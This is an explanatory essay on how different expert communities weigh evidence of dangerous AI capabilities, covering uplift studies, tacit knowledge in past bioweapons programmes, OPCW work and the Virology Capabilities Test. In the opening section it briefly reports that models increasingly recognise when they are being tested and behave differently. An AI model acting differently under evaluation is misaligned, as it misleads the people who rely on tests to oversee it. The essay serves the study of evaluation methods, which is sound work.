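# How Domain Experts and AI Safety Researchers Agree on Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities

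## The communities involved and what each counts as evidence

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The companies that build the strongest models run these tests, as do a few government institutes and independent groups. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described four kinds in an early account of its work: question sets that quickly gauge what a model knows; red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards; studies of people working with and without the model; and tests of agents, systems that plan and act over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according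 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts.

People often disagree about what the test results show, and much of the time they are arguing about a step that comes after the test.

### From a test score to a release decision

In the institute's early work, for example, researchers asked a set of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Acting on that test result takes three steps, and a reader can accept one but reject the next. The first is a claim about the models (they know a good deal of microbiology), the second is a claim about risk (a person with bad intentions would get further with one than without), and the third is a decision to release the model, release it with safeguards, or hold it back.

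The claim about the model depends on what the questions measure. The questions form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it was designed to measure. Recall of facts about microbes may or may not go with skill at growing them. The score also needs a human baseline, the score of people on the same test, because 60% is better than a working microbiologist's result if she gets 50% but well below it if she gets 90%. Such baselines are often weak. *Position* (2025), a systematic review of 115 of them, found shortcomings in their methods. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to get a model's best performance. If they make little effort, the score is low, and a determined user may later get much more out of the same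 model. For this reason OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats any one-off elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the limits of the method.

Judging the risk from a capability requires a threat model, which states who might attack, with what skills and resources, and by what route. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, requires a threat model before the term "dangerous capability" can be used. Help that would be useless to a trained virologist may matter a great deal to a beginner, and vice versa. The risk also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If a weapon requires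 a lot of it, a model with perfect book knowledge may make little difference. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI gives weight to practical barriers, including the expertise involved and physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. One of the main disputes in the field is how far similar reasoning applies to biology.

Even within a single company, the size of the harm considered varies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability could therefore count as a risk under the first document without meeting the second's threshold.

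Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold also means choosing which way to err. According to OpenAI, some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. The company then weighs further evidence, such as red-teaming by experts. When it still could not rule the capability out, it has sometimes treated the model as over the threshold without direct evidence that it was. A scientist looking for proof of an effect would call that result inconclusive. A safety team can agree and still treat it as a reason for safeguards, because the team must decide what to do before anyone knows whether the model has the capability.

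The people who test AI systems often do not decide how to act on the results. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The AI Safety Institute said it was not responsible for release decisions and declined to call any system "safe".

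### Five communities

Five groups are involved in testing AI for dangerous capabilities. Weapons scholars study past attempts by states and terrorists to make weapons of mass destruction. They want evidence that covers a whole programme, including its organisation, materials and tacit knowledge, and are not persuaded by success at one isolated task. Model evaluators design and run the tests, and they trust results that someone else can repeat on the next model under the same conditions. Trial methodologists draw on medicine, economics and psychology, and prefer randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to groups with and without the AI and compare the results. Security testers, who break into computer systems with the owners' permission, are convinced by attacks that work against a realistic target. Safety researchers and the company staff who decide on releases want evidence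 strong enough to rule out a catastrophe and early enough to act on.

The groups overlap a lot. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people experienced in running trials of AI assistance and discussed 16 studies with them; 12 of the research teams included experts in the subject being tested, and eight included social scientists. Still, the groups tend to object at different points. A weapons scholar can accept a benchmark score but deny that it bears on risk, while a trial methodologist will object sooner, because nobody measured what people did with the model.

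### The word "uplift"

All of these groups talk about uplift, which in its most useful sense means how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four organisations and shows that they have not kept to that sense. By its account, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, applies the word to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, which would include an accountant working faster. The UK institute limited the word to bad actors and harmful tasks, with existing tools such as internet search as the comparison. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but did not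 define how to measure it. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants involved.

That description of OpenAI is based on a 2024 document and doesn't fit the company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes uplift to small organisations that mount cyber operations and "minor uplift" to experts in biology and chemistry. So OpenAI now uses "uplift" to mean help to people, as the others do, but its baseline is different. For novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat, it compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

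The choice of baseline can change how dangerous a model appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 novices in 100 complete a task with the tools of 2021, 30 complete it with today's ordinary tools, including older chatbots, and 36 complete it with a new model. The new model multiplies success by 3.6 compared with the 2021 tools but by only 1.2 compared with today's, so two honest analysts could report a serious danger and a trivial one from the same experiment. If the baseline moves every year, each model in a long series could look harmless because the one before was already in use. If the baseline stays fixed, a company could end up guarding against help that any attacker can already get elsewhere.

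Published ratios are hard to compare for other reasons too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from a controlled trial combined with expert red-teaming. The same table lists 4.16 for the gain in accuracy of 57 novices who worked on computers rather than in a laboratory. The studies used different designs and tested different models, so readers cannot conclude that 4.16 indicates greater danger than 2.53.

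The word "uplift" also prejudges the result. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because in some such studies access to AI brings no improvement. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute had raised the possibility that models might make novices perform worse because they are frequently wrong. In the institute's own early cyber work, specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits divided an attack into separate tasks and scored language models against the performance of experts. The conclusion, however, was that the models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. The institute itself pointed out that the study had no group of people working without a model.

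One remedy is to specify the threat model first. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion of uplift "not well defined" and finds it clearer once researchers have specified the actor, the motive and the resources. This settles the meaning within one study but does little to make studies comparable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish the scores of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, along with the ratio and its confidence interval, so that readers can see which scores the ratio compares. A rule of this kind belongs in a reporting standard, which lists what a study must disclose but does not rate the study's quality. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is such a standard for chemical and biological tests, but its first version leaves out some of the details that matter in uplift studies.

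### Working together without agreeing

Historians and sociologists of science have studied how groups with different standards of evidence have built things together. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, borrowed from anthropology the idea of a trading zone, a setting in which groups with different theories agree on rules for working together. Peoples with no common language can trade goods even if the goods mean quite different things to each of them. Similarly, Galison found that the physicists and engineers who developed radar came to share terms such as "equivalent circuit" without having to adopt each other's theories. Physicists represented an equivalent circuit in the symbols of field theory, while engineers treated it as an extension of the radio toolkit. Galison likened this shared vocabulary to a pidgin, the simplified language that develops between trading peoples.

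People who work across fields can misread each other's evidence. During the development of magnetic resonance imaging, surgeons mistook an artefact of how operators were using the machine for a lesion. An engineer who knew the machine would have recognised the artefact. It took someone trained in both physics and surgery to spot the confusion and work out procedures to correct it. A manager may make the same mistake with "uplift", reading a high ratio as a measure of danger when a trial methodologist would recognise the effect of an old baseline.

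Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in their 1989 study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. A boundary object is something, such as a form or a dataset, that different groups can all use while understanding it differently. At the museum, amateur collectors and professional zoologists used the same specimens, field notes and maps for different purposes. The objects were flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Star and Griesemer also stressed the importance of standardised methods, which "uplift" lacks. The word is widely used, but there is no agreed method for measuring it like those climate modellers built into their shared protocols. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argued that making a boundary object is always to some degree an exercise of power over the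 others who use it. A company that writes a test and also sets the pass mark has this kind of power.

A boundary organisation answers to two communities, such as scientists and governments, and mediates between them. David Guston introduced the term in 1999 with American politics in mind. Two years later, Clark Miller objected that the concept treats science and politics as fixed and separate, which they are not in international affairs. AI testing also departs from the two-community definition, because the company that owns the AI model is a third party with its own interests. The UK institute is part of a government department, employs researchers and tests companies' models. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results, but this limits how far it can answer to other scientists.

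### The charge of insularity

Such cooperation is easier when outsiders can inspect the work, but critics of AI safety have doubted that they can. Shazeda Ahmed led the best-known study, a 2024 ethnography of the field, with colleagues from Princeton University's centre for information technology policy (CITP). They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other in this community. For example, a student may learn about the problem on a forum and then find papers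 that address it there. Members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy bodies.

Ethnography can show how a community holds together, but not that a particular finding about a particular model is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe the community. Journalists have since added detail on its funding and publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main backer. Many researchers skip peer review and post their work on forums and preprint servers because, they say, it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of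 AI is like three years elsewhere. A review that arrives after a model's release is too late to inform that release, but it can still inform the next one, so speed is a better reason to publish before review than to skip review altogether.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, replies to Ahmed and colleagues with a set of rules. Navaie reads their study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, risks intellectual monoculture and has outsized influence on policy. The rules are meant to open the community's claims to challenge from outside, even if the community itself stays close-knit. Navaie argues that most AI research demonstrates that a system can do something, which average performance measures fairly. Safety research has to show that a system will not do something under the worst conditions, so the 0.1% of failures matters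 more than the 99.9% of successes.

Eight principles follow, including preregistration, the reporting of null results, claims in proportion to the evidence, and independent verification. The requirements grow with the stakes. Exploratory work has to label its conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and record its uncertainties, while a claim used to justify deployment has to meet all eight principles. For material too dangerous to publish, Navaie proposes a ladder of disclosure with four steps: full release, redacted release, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that withholds anything must give its reasons and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. These requirements are meant to let an outsider reconstruct and contest a claim, and they do not certify that a system is safe.

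The evidence for the proposal is limited so far. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making systems act compatibly with human values, and found independent verification of the central claim in none of them. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such verification extends up to 27.8%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. Only three concerned red-teaming or safety evaluation, so the pilot is only loosely relevant to dangerous capability tests, and Navaie was the only coder. In a separate trial of the scoring scheme on eight papers, a second coder checked three. Navaie accepts that the code is a proposal that has not yet been validated, and expects competition to hinder it because a company that alone submits its safety claims to hostile replication takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. To address this,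 Navaie suggests that conferences make such checks a condition of acceptance and that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

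## Why weapons scholars look at whole programmes

Scholars who study past weapons programmes interview former weapons scientists and read what governments and courts have released to reconstruct how a programme got from a decision to a usable weapon, or where it stalled. So they ask for evidence about the whole path, from acquiring an agent to using it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made this case in the most detail. In a 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said analysts often misjudge bioweapons because they carry over the habit of tracking access to materials and technology from the study of nuclear weapons. Biological equipment is sold openly because it has peaceful uses, so these analysts conclude that anyone can make a bioweapon. Her oral history of the American and Soviet programmes led her to look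 for a barrier other than access.

### Why a recipe is not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions are incomplete. A protocol contains only what its writers could put into words, so it leaves out skills they may not know they are using. It also describes what worked in one laboratory. Another laboratory will have different water, reagents, equipment and staff, so somebody has to adapt the method.

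Her main example is Soviet anthrax. Scientists at a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the factory and its surroundings took three further years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original. The makers of the Soviet smallpox weapon also had samples and protocols, and they too needed its designers on site.

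A chatbot that gives a novice a protocol therefore gives less than the staff at Stepnogorsk started with. Unlike a document, it can answer questions, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a novice could tell a good answer from a bad one. Even a correct answer is only more text, so the novice would still have to learn the manual skills and adjust the method to local conditions.

She also argues that the missing knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills, some of them unconscious, that others can learn only by working alongside them for a long time. Teams know things that no single member knows, and much of this is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and management structures can help or hinder learning. Most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise, and they tend to organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes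 learning harder.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons and technology, found something similar in open science. She interviewed the researchers who announced in 2002 that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and found that one step in their method depended on hands-on skill that people in the laboratory had learned through practice. Many commentators had taken the announcement as a sign that a published sequence was now enough to make a virus.

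Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris studied how people talk about such skills by observing meetings on biosecurity and on synthetic biology, a field that tries to make organisms easier to engineer. They rejected the idea that synthetic biology was "de-skilling" biology, calling it a myth. They also found that the same kinds of people stressed tacit knowledge in one setting and played it down in another, in line with their institutions' goals. An expert's statement that laboratory work is hard or easy is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with a record of what someone managed to do.

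### Why one stage says little about the rest

A group that has grown a dangerous agent does not yet have a weapon as these scholars define it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists the stages as agent selection, production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing, dissemination and weaponisation, each of which requires its own skills. Living agents are sensitive to handling at every stage. Both the American and Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve, and agents that failed partway through the process.

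Testing a model on one stage can reveal little about how much it would help a whole weapons programme. Suppose a programme has seven stages that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance. The programme then has less than a 1% chance of success. A model that makes one stage certain raises that chance to about 1.6%, while a model that raises every stage to 75% brings it to about 13%. Yet an evaluation limited to the first model's best stage would rank that model as the more dangerous of the two. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, whereas in real programmes a choice that makes production easier may ruin the product for a later stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this the problem of integration.

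The arithmetic also supports her critics' case, because a general-purpose model might help modestly at many stages, and those gains would multiply. She objects to inferring the risk from one stage alone, which leaves open how much a model would help across all of them.

The answer also depends on who is using the model. Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge writes that AI's usefulness varies with the stage of the work, what the group can already do, and how well it can absorb new knowledge. She cites a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that AI tools could help to design toxins and other biological molecules, but could not design a new virus. The second judgement was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers reported that they had used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and had grown working examples, as Richard Moulange of the Centre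 for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recounted in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The National Academies had also warned that better design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product in the laboratory. The virus experiment does little to challenge that warning, because scientists did the laboratory work.

### Materials, scale and inspection in chemistry

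The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports that the group had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. The strain was not virulent enough, and faults in the preparation and spraying would probably have prevented harm even with a more dangerous strain.

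The cult's chemists got further. They made the nerve agent sarin and used it in deadly attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, and thousands sought treatment. But the plant the cult built to make sarin in bulk never worked as planned.

The materials explain part of the difference. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination that a chemist can usually ignore may multiply in a biological culture and overwhelm it within hours. Aum's record suggests that a group with money and trained chemists could make a small quantity of a chemical weapon, and that producing it at scale was harder. But Aum is only one group, and its biologists may simply have been worse than its chemists.

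Chemical weapons experts pay close attention to materials and quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose, however they are made. States declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. These experts largely trust physical evidence, such as an unexplained stock of an ingredient or equipment that does not fit a factory's stated business.

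The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system of this kind, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants its members to create one. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum as cases in which the mere prospect of an inspection or a police raid disrupted a programme. Such a threat can lead people to stop work, move equipment or destroy part of their stock, and living agents tolerate these disruptions badly.

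The OPCW has studied AI closely since 2024, when it held a conference on the subject with Morocco in Rabat. One theme was that every region should share in the benefits of AI (OPCW secretariat note, 2025). A working group on AI began work in January 2025. The director-general told the organisation's scientific advisers that AI remained a priority but encouraged them to keep a broad perspective (OPCW account of the advisers' meeting, 2025).

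The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, presents the findings of the 15-member working group. Its account of the past is close to that of the weapons scholars. Illicit synthesis of highly toxic chemicals used to require extensive tacit knowledge of troubleshooting, optimisation and scale-up, and access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. The group found that AI tools now lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and shorten the work. Someone with a plan still needs the ingredients, but the group also wanted the OPCW to explore whether AI could identify routes that avoid controlled chemicals, which would make the ingredients easier to get.

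Automation worried the OPCW advisers more directly. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment, so the person who designs the work may be far from the chemicals. The advisers cited a RAND paper that had identified 15 organisations of this kind. They warned that if such services reduce the need for human skill, the traditional signs of weapons-related activity could change, and inspectors would have to learn new ones.

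The group made 16 recommendations, but none was to study how much a chatbot helps a person make a weapon. The closest was to hold exercises that explore real uses of automated laboratories. The group also recommended that the OPCW list the companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses, develop indicators of misuse, and use AI in its own work, for example to process declarations. The OPCW advisers acknowledged that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they thought it could contribute to certification standards.

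### How far the historical record reaches

The historical record is small. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It summarises the study as finding that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Scholars know in detail how only a few of the 23 programmes worked. Among terrorist groups, the usual examples are Aum and al-Qaeda.

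Much of the evidence is also secret. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that the people who understand the risks best mostly work in laboratories and government and do not write about them publicly, so the discussion is left to advocacy groups with reasons to emphasize the worst case. Secrecy can also hide reasons for alarm. Moulange cites Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who told a US Senate committee that the classified record contained evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Such a desire does not show an ability to make the weapons, and outsiders cannot check for either.

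Even a well-known case can be read in more than one way. Olvera attributes Aum's anthrax failure to a lack of judgement, since the cult's specialists had never practised the particular steps involved. Moulange thinks an AI could help to correct some of the publicly recorded mistakes today. They also describe the strain differently. Olvera writes of a harmless one found in nature, while Moulange writes of a vaccine strain. The details of the failure matter because a chatbot could tell a group that it had the wrong strain far more easily than it could teach the group to judge a preparation by eye. One of Olvera's readers, who had worked with DNA, blamed the episode on "freakish incompetence" that might not recur.

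Every case in the record also predates capable AI. The transfer at Stepnogorsk relied on visiting scientists, and the time it took does not indicate how much faster it would have been with an adviser available at any hour. Weapons scholars had accepted a version of this point before the current models existed. In a paper the University of Sussex put online in 2023, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already contributed to a partial erosion of tacit knowledge.

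### The case that the barrier is overstated

The most direct attack comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological abilities. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Following a procedure correctly and recognising common failures take weeks to months to learn, adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that the expert skills are a real barrier but hold that the simplest route to serious harm needs only the basic ones.

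To show that basic skills are common, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms, each year. The figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, working equipment and lawful supplies, so the figures are much weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret. The SecureBio authors do not claim that basic training makes anyone ready to build a weapon, but in a passage that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, they do claim that a lack of laboratory skill was not what held novices back in the past. Olvera draws nearly the opposite lesson from Aum.

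Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey made a similar argument for RAND in 2025. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their case study of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb alone, without scientific training, from information he found online. He had to choose among alternatives and troubleshoot repeatedly. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the manipulations used with animal viruses, and they think models can put much of the supposedly unwritten know-how into words. The case is good evidence that a determined amateur can complete a long technical project. But building a bomb doesn't require keeping organisms alive, and Aum's mixed record is another reason to be careful about applying lessons from chemistry to biology.

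Tests of experts also provide evidence. Donoughe wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* on leaving the post of director of SecureBio's AI group. Donoughe reports there that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to write down what they know for others. Moulange adds that AI models have outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, but acknowledges that such a test cannot easily cover physical skills.

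Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article predates the SecureBio post but answers much of it. She argues that some analysts reduce tacit knowledge to laboratory tips that a better tool could write down, and so leave out the knowledge held by teams and organisations. SecureBio does mention this communal knowledge, but argues that what matters is which kinds of knowledge a person must actually have to bring about a dangerous outcome.

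The two sides are closer on the facts than the word "myth" implies. Stepnogorsk's three years of adaptation fit SecureBio's estimate of months to years for that kind of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, and Moulange thinks that people and groups of middling ability stand to gain more than novices. They disagree mainly about the threat model. Soviet anthrax had to be made in bulk and spread over a target because anthrax does not pass readily from person to person, whereas a pathogen that causes a pandemic spreads by itself. If that is the threat, several of the later stages where past programmes failed matter less, and the history of anthrax is a weaker guide. The trouble with the smallpox weapon shows that a contagious agent can also be hard to produce, but there too a state was trying to produce it.

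### What would change each side's mind

In the 2025 laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices with AI completed a series of virology tasks no more often than novices with internet search. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice. The trial therefore does not settle whether the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skills or because the advice was bad.

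The most telling result for weapons scholars would be a small team, with no mentor, getting a method developed elsewhere to work in an unfamiliar laboratory within weeks. The team would use a harmless organism and rely on AI in place of the visiting experts who helped at Stepnogorsk. Success across several linked stages would count for far more than success at one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks for roughly this kind of evidence when she calls for researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI in real experiments, where they get stuck and how they recover.

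SecureBio's position would be weaker if novices with accurate advice and several weeks of practice still failed at the basic techniques, or if careful study found that a large share of expertise cannot be put into words. Donoughe himself treats the size of that share as an open question. In chemistry, an inspector would want evidence that AI had removed a physical obstacle, such as by helping an inexperienced group scale up production of a harmless compound. No lawful experiment can follow a real weapon through to its use, so both sides will continue to judge the last stages from history and inference from safer tasks.

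## Why model evaluators rely on repeatable tests

Model evaluators know that answering questions about virology is very different from making a virus, but they use question-based tests because companies release new models faster than anyone can run laboratory experiments on them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI gave testers access to the model on 26 October 2026 and released it on 17 November. The testers delivered their first findings in four days and a final report in under three weeks, which would have been too little time for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

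### A ranking of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes the fullest case for relying on such tests. It ranks four kinds of evidence by how far they should convince a sceptic. Theoretical arguments, which include reasoning from the failures of past weapons programmes, interviews with experts and forecasting exercises, rank lowest. They take few resources and drew the first researchers and funders into the field, but they won't persuade anyone who doubts that lessons carry over from one domain to another. Evaluations come next, followed by uplift studies in real laboratories. Actual attacks or near misses in which AI played a part rank highest. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that it would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first such attackers to be people who were already almost capable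 of an attack, which would make that harder to prove.

Weapons scholars could object to the "theoretical" label on the bottom rung. The five years at the Stepnogorsk factory are historical fact, and are theoretical only in that someone must argue from them to a case involving AI.

A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, by SecureBio's estimate, while an uplift study with enough participants to detect a real effect costs millions. The gap widens with every new model, because evaluators can reuse their questions, while researchers running a trial have to recruit participants again. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage a good trial once a year. It likens evaluations to the test-tube studies that come before clinical trials of a drug. One reader of the post replied that a positive trial result would not necessarily become outdated, because a stronger successor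 would presumably do at least as well. Cheap tests help most after a trial finds no effect, since that result does become outdated and the tests can check whether newer models still make the mistakes that held the volunteers back.

Repeatable tests also let evaluators compare models. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, and runs each test with identical settings. A trial, by contrast, covers one group of volunteers using the models available at the time.

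If a model cannot answer practical questions about growing a virus even when testers do everything they can to help it, it is unlikely to coach a beginner through the work. Like OpenAI, SecureBio therefore accepts a poor score as evidence for ruling out a capability, provided that the elicitation was good. Good elicitation matters because wrongly ruling out a capability could lead to the release of a model that helps someone start an epidemic, which is far worse than the unnecessary safeguards that result from a false alarm.

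### How virologists and evaluators built a test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known product of this approach. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to SecureBio, the test covers practical laboratory work, such as growing cultures and finding out why an experiment failed, but only methods that could be used in a weapons programme as well as in medicine. It excludes general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

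Virologists wrote the questions and other experts in the field reviewed them, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results from a revised version of the test. The writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet and which often drew on tacit knowledge, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* explains that a typical question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which factors the researcher should change. Many questions include an image to interpret. The original test had 322 questions, and the revised version has 279, of which 107 use text alone.

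Each question has four to ten statements. The test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones, and gets no partial credit. The score is the share of questions answered entirely correctly. Someone who guessed true or false at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question once in 1,024.

The evaluators set the human baseline by giving virologists questions from their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The experts scored about 22% on average.

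All-or-nothing scoring can turn a moderate difference in knowledge into a threefold difference in results. Suppose an expert judges 80% of individual statements correctly and makes errors independently of each other. On questions with seven statements, that expert would score 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%, while an expert who judged 93% correctly would score about 60%. The virologists' low scores therefore don't mean that they know only a fifth of their subject. The ban on consulting colleagues allows a clean measurement of individuals, but it removes the shared knowledge of teams that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential to laboratory work.

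The first model scores already exceeded the baseline. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the expert virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models used in science. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test. By November it had measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting questions the model refused to answer. Models that anyone can download are close behind. Reflection AI compared 13 of them on the text-only questions of the revised test, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

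GPT-6.2 Astra probably didn't get much of its high score from clues in the wording of the questions, because it scored about the same on the original test and on SecureBio's revised version, which is harder to beat with such clues. Its score is also evidence against the idea that specialists do so badly because the answer key is full of mistakes, since a faulty key would keep marking correct answers wrong. Neither point would hold if the answers had leaked into the model's training data.

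With scores this high, evaluators can seldom cite a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. If a model beats every expert on a virology test, the test cannot help show that the model lacks knowledge of virology. Evaluators can still use the test to rule out that knowledge in much weaker models and to track differences among strong ones.

### How a score can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, sometimes for trivial reasons. Reflection AI used testing software that prompted models to answer in a template containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their clear answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. Refusals cause a larger distortion. On a sister test about human pathogens, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Counting those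 refusals as errors makes the model appear ignorant, but excluding them means judging it on the small and perhaps unrepresentative set of questions it was willing to answer.

Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, because it can recite an answer without being able to work it out. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from published benchmarks, a few participants found some of them posted online in full. Anything a novice can find with a search engine may also end up in a model's training data. Cyber benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a model often proves its success by retrieving a secret string. *CVE-Bench v2.0* says that its benchmark used to store these strings in the test files and now generates new ones for each run. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another remedy, an exploratory OpenAI biology test built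 on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Those results could not have leaked through a publication, but 21 is a small number from which to judge a model.

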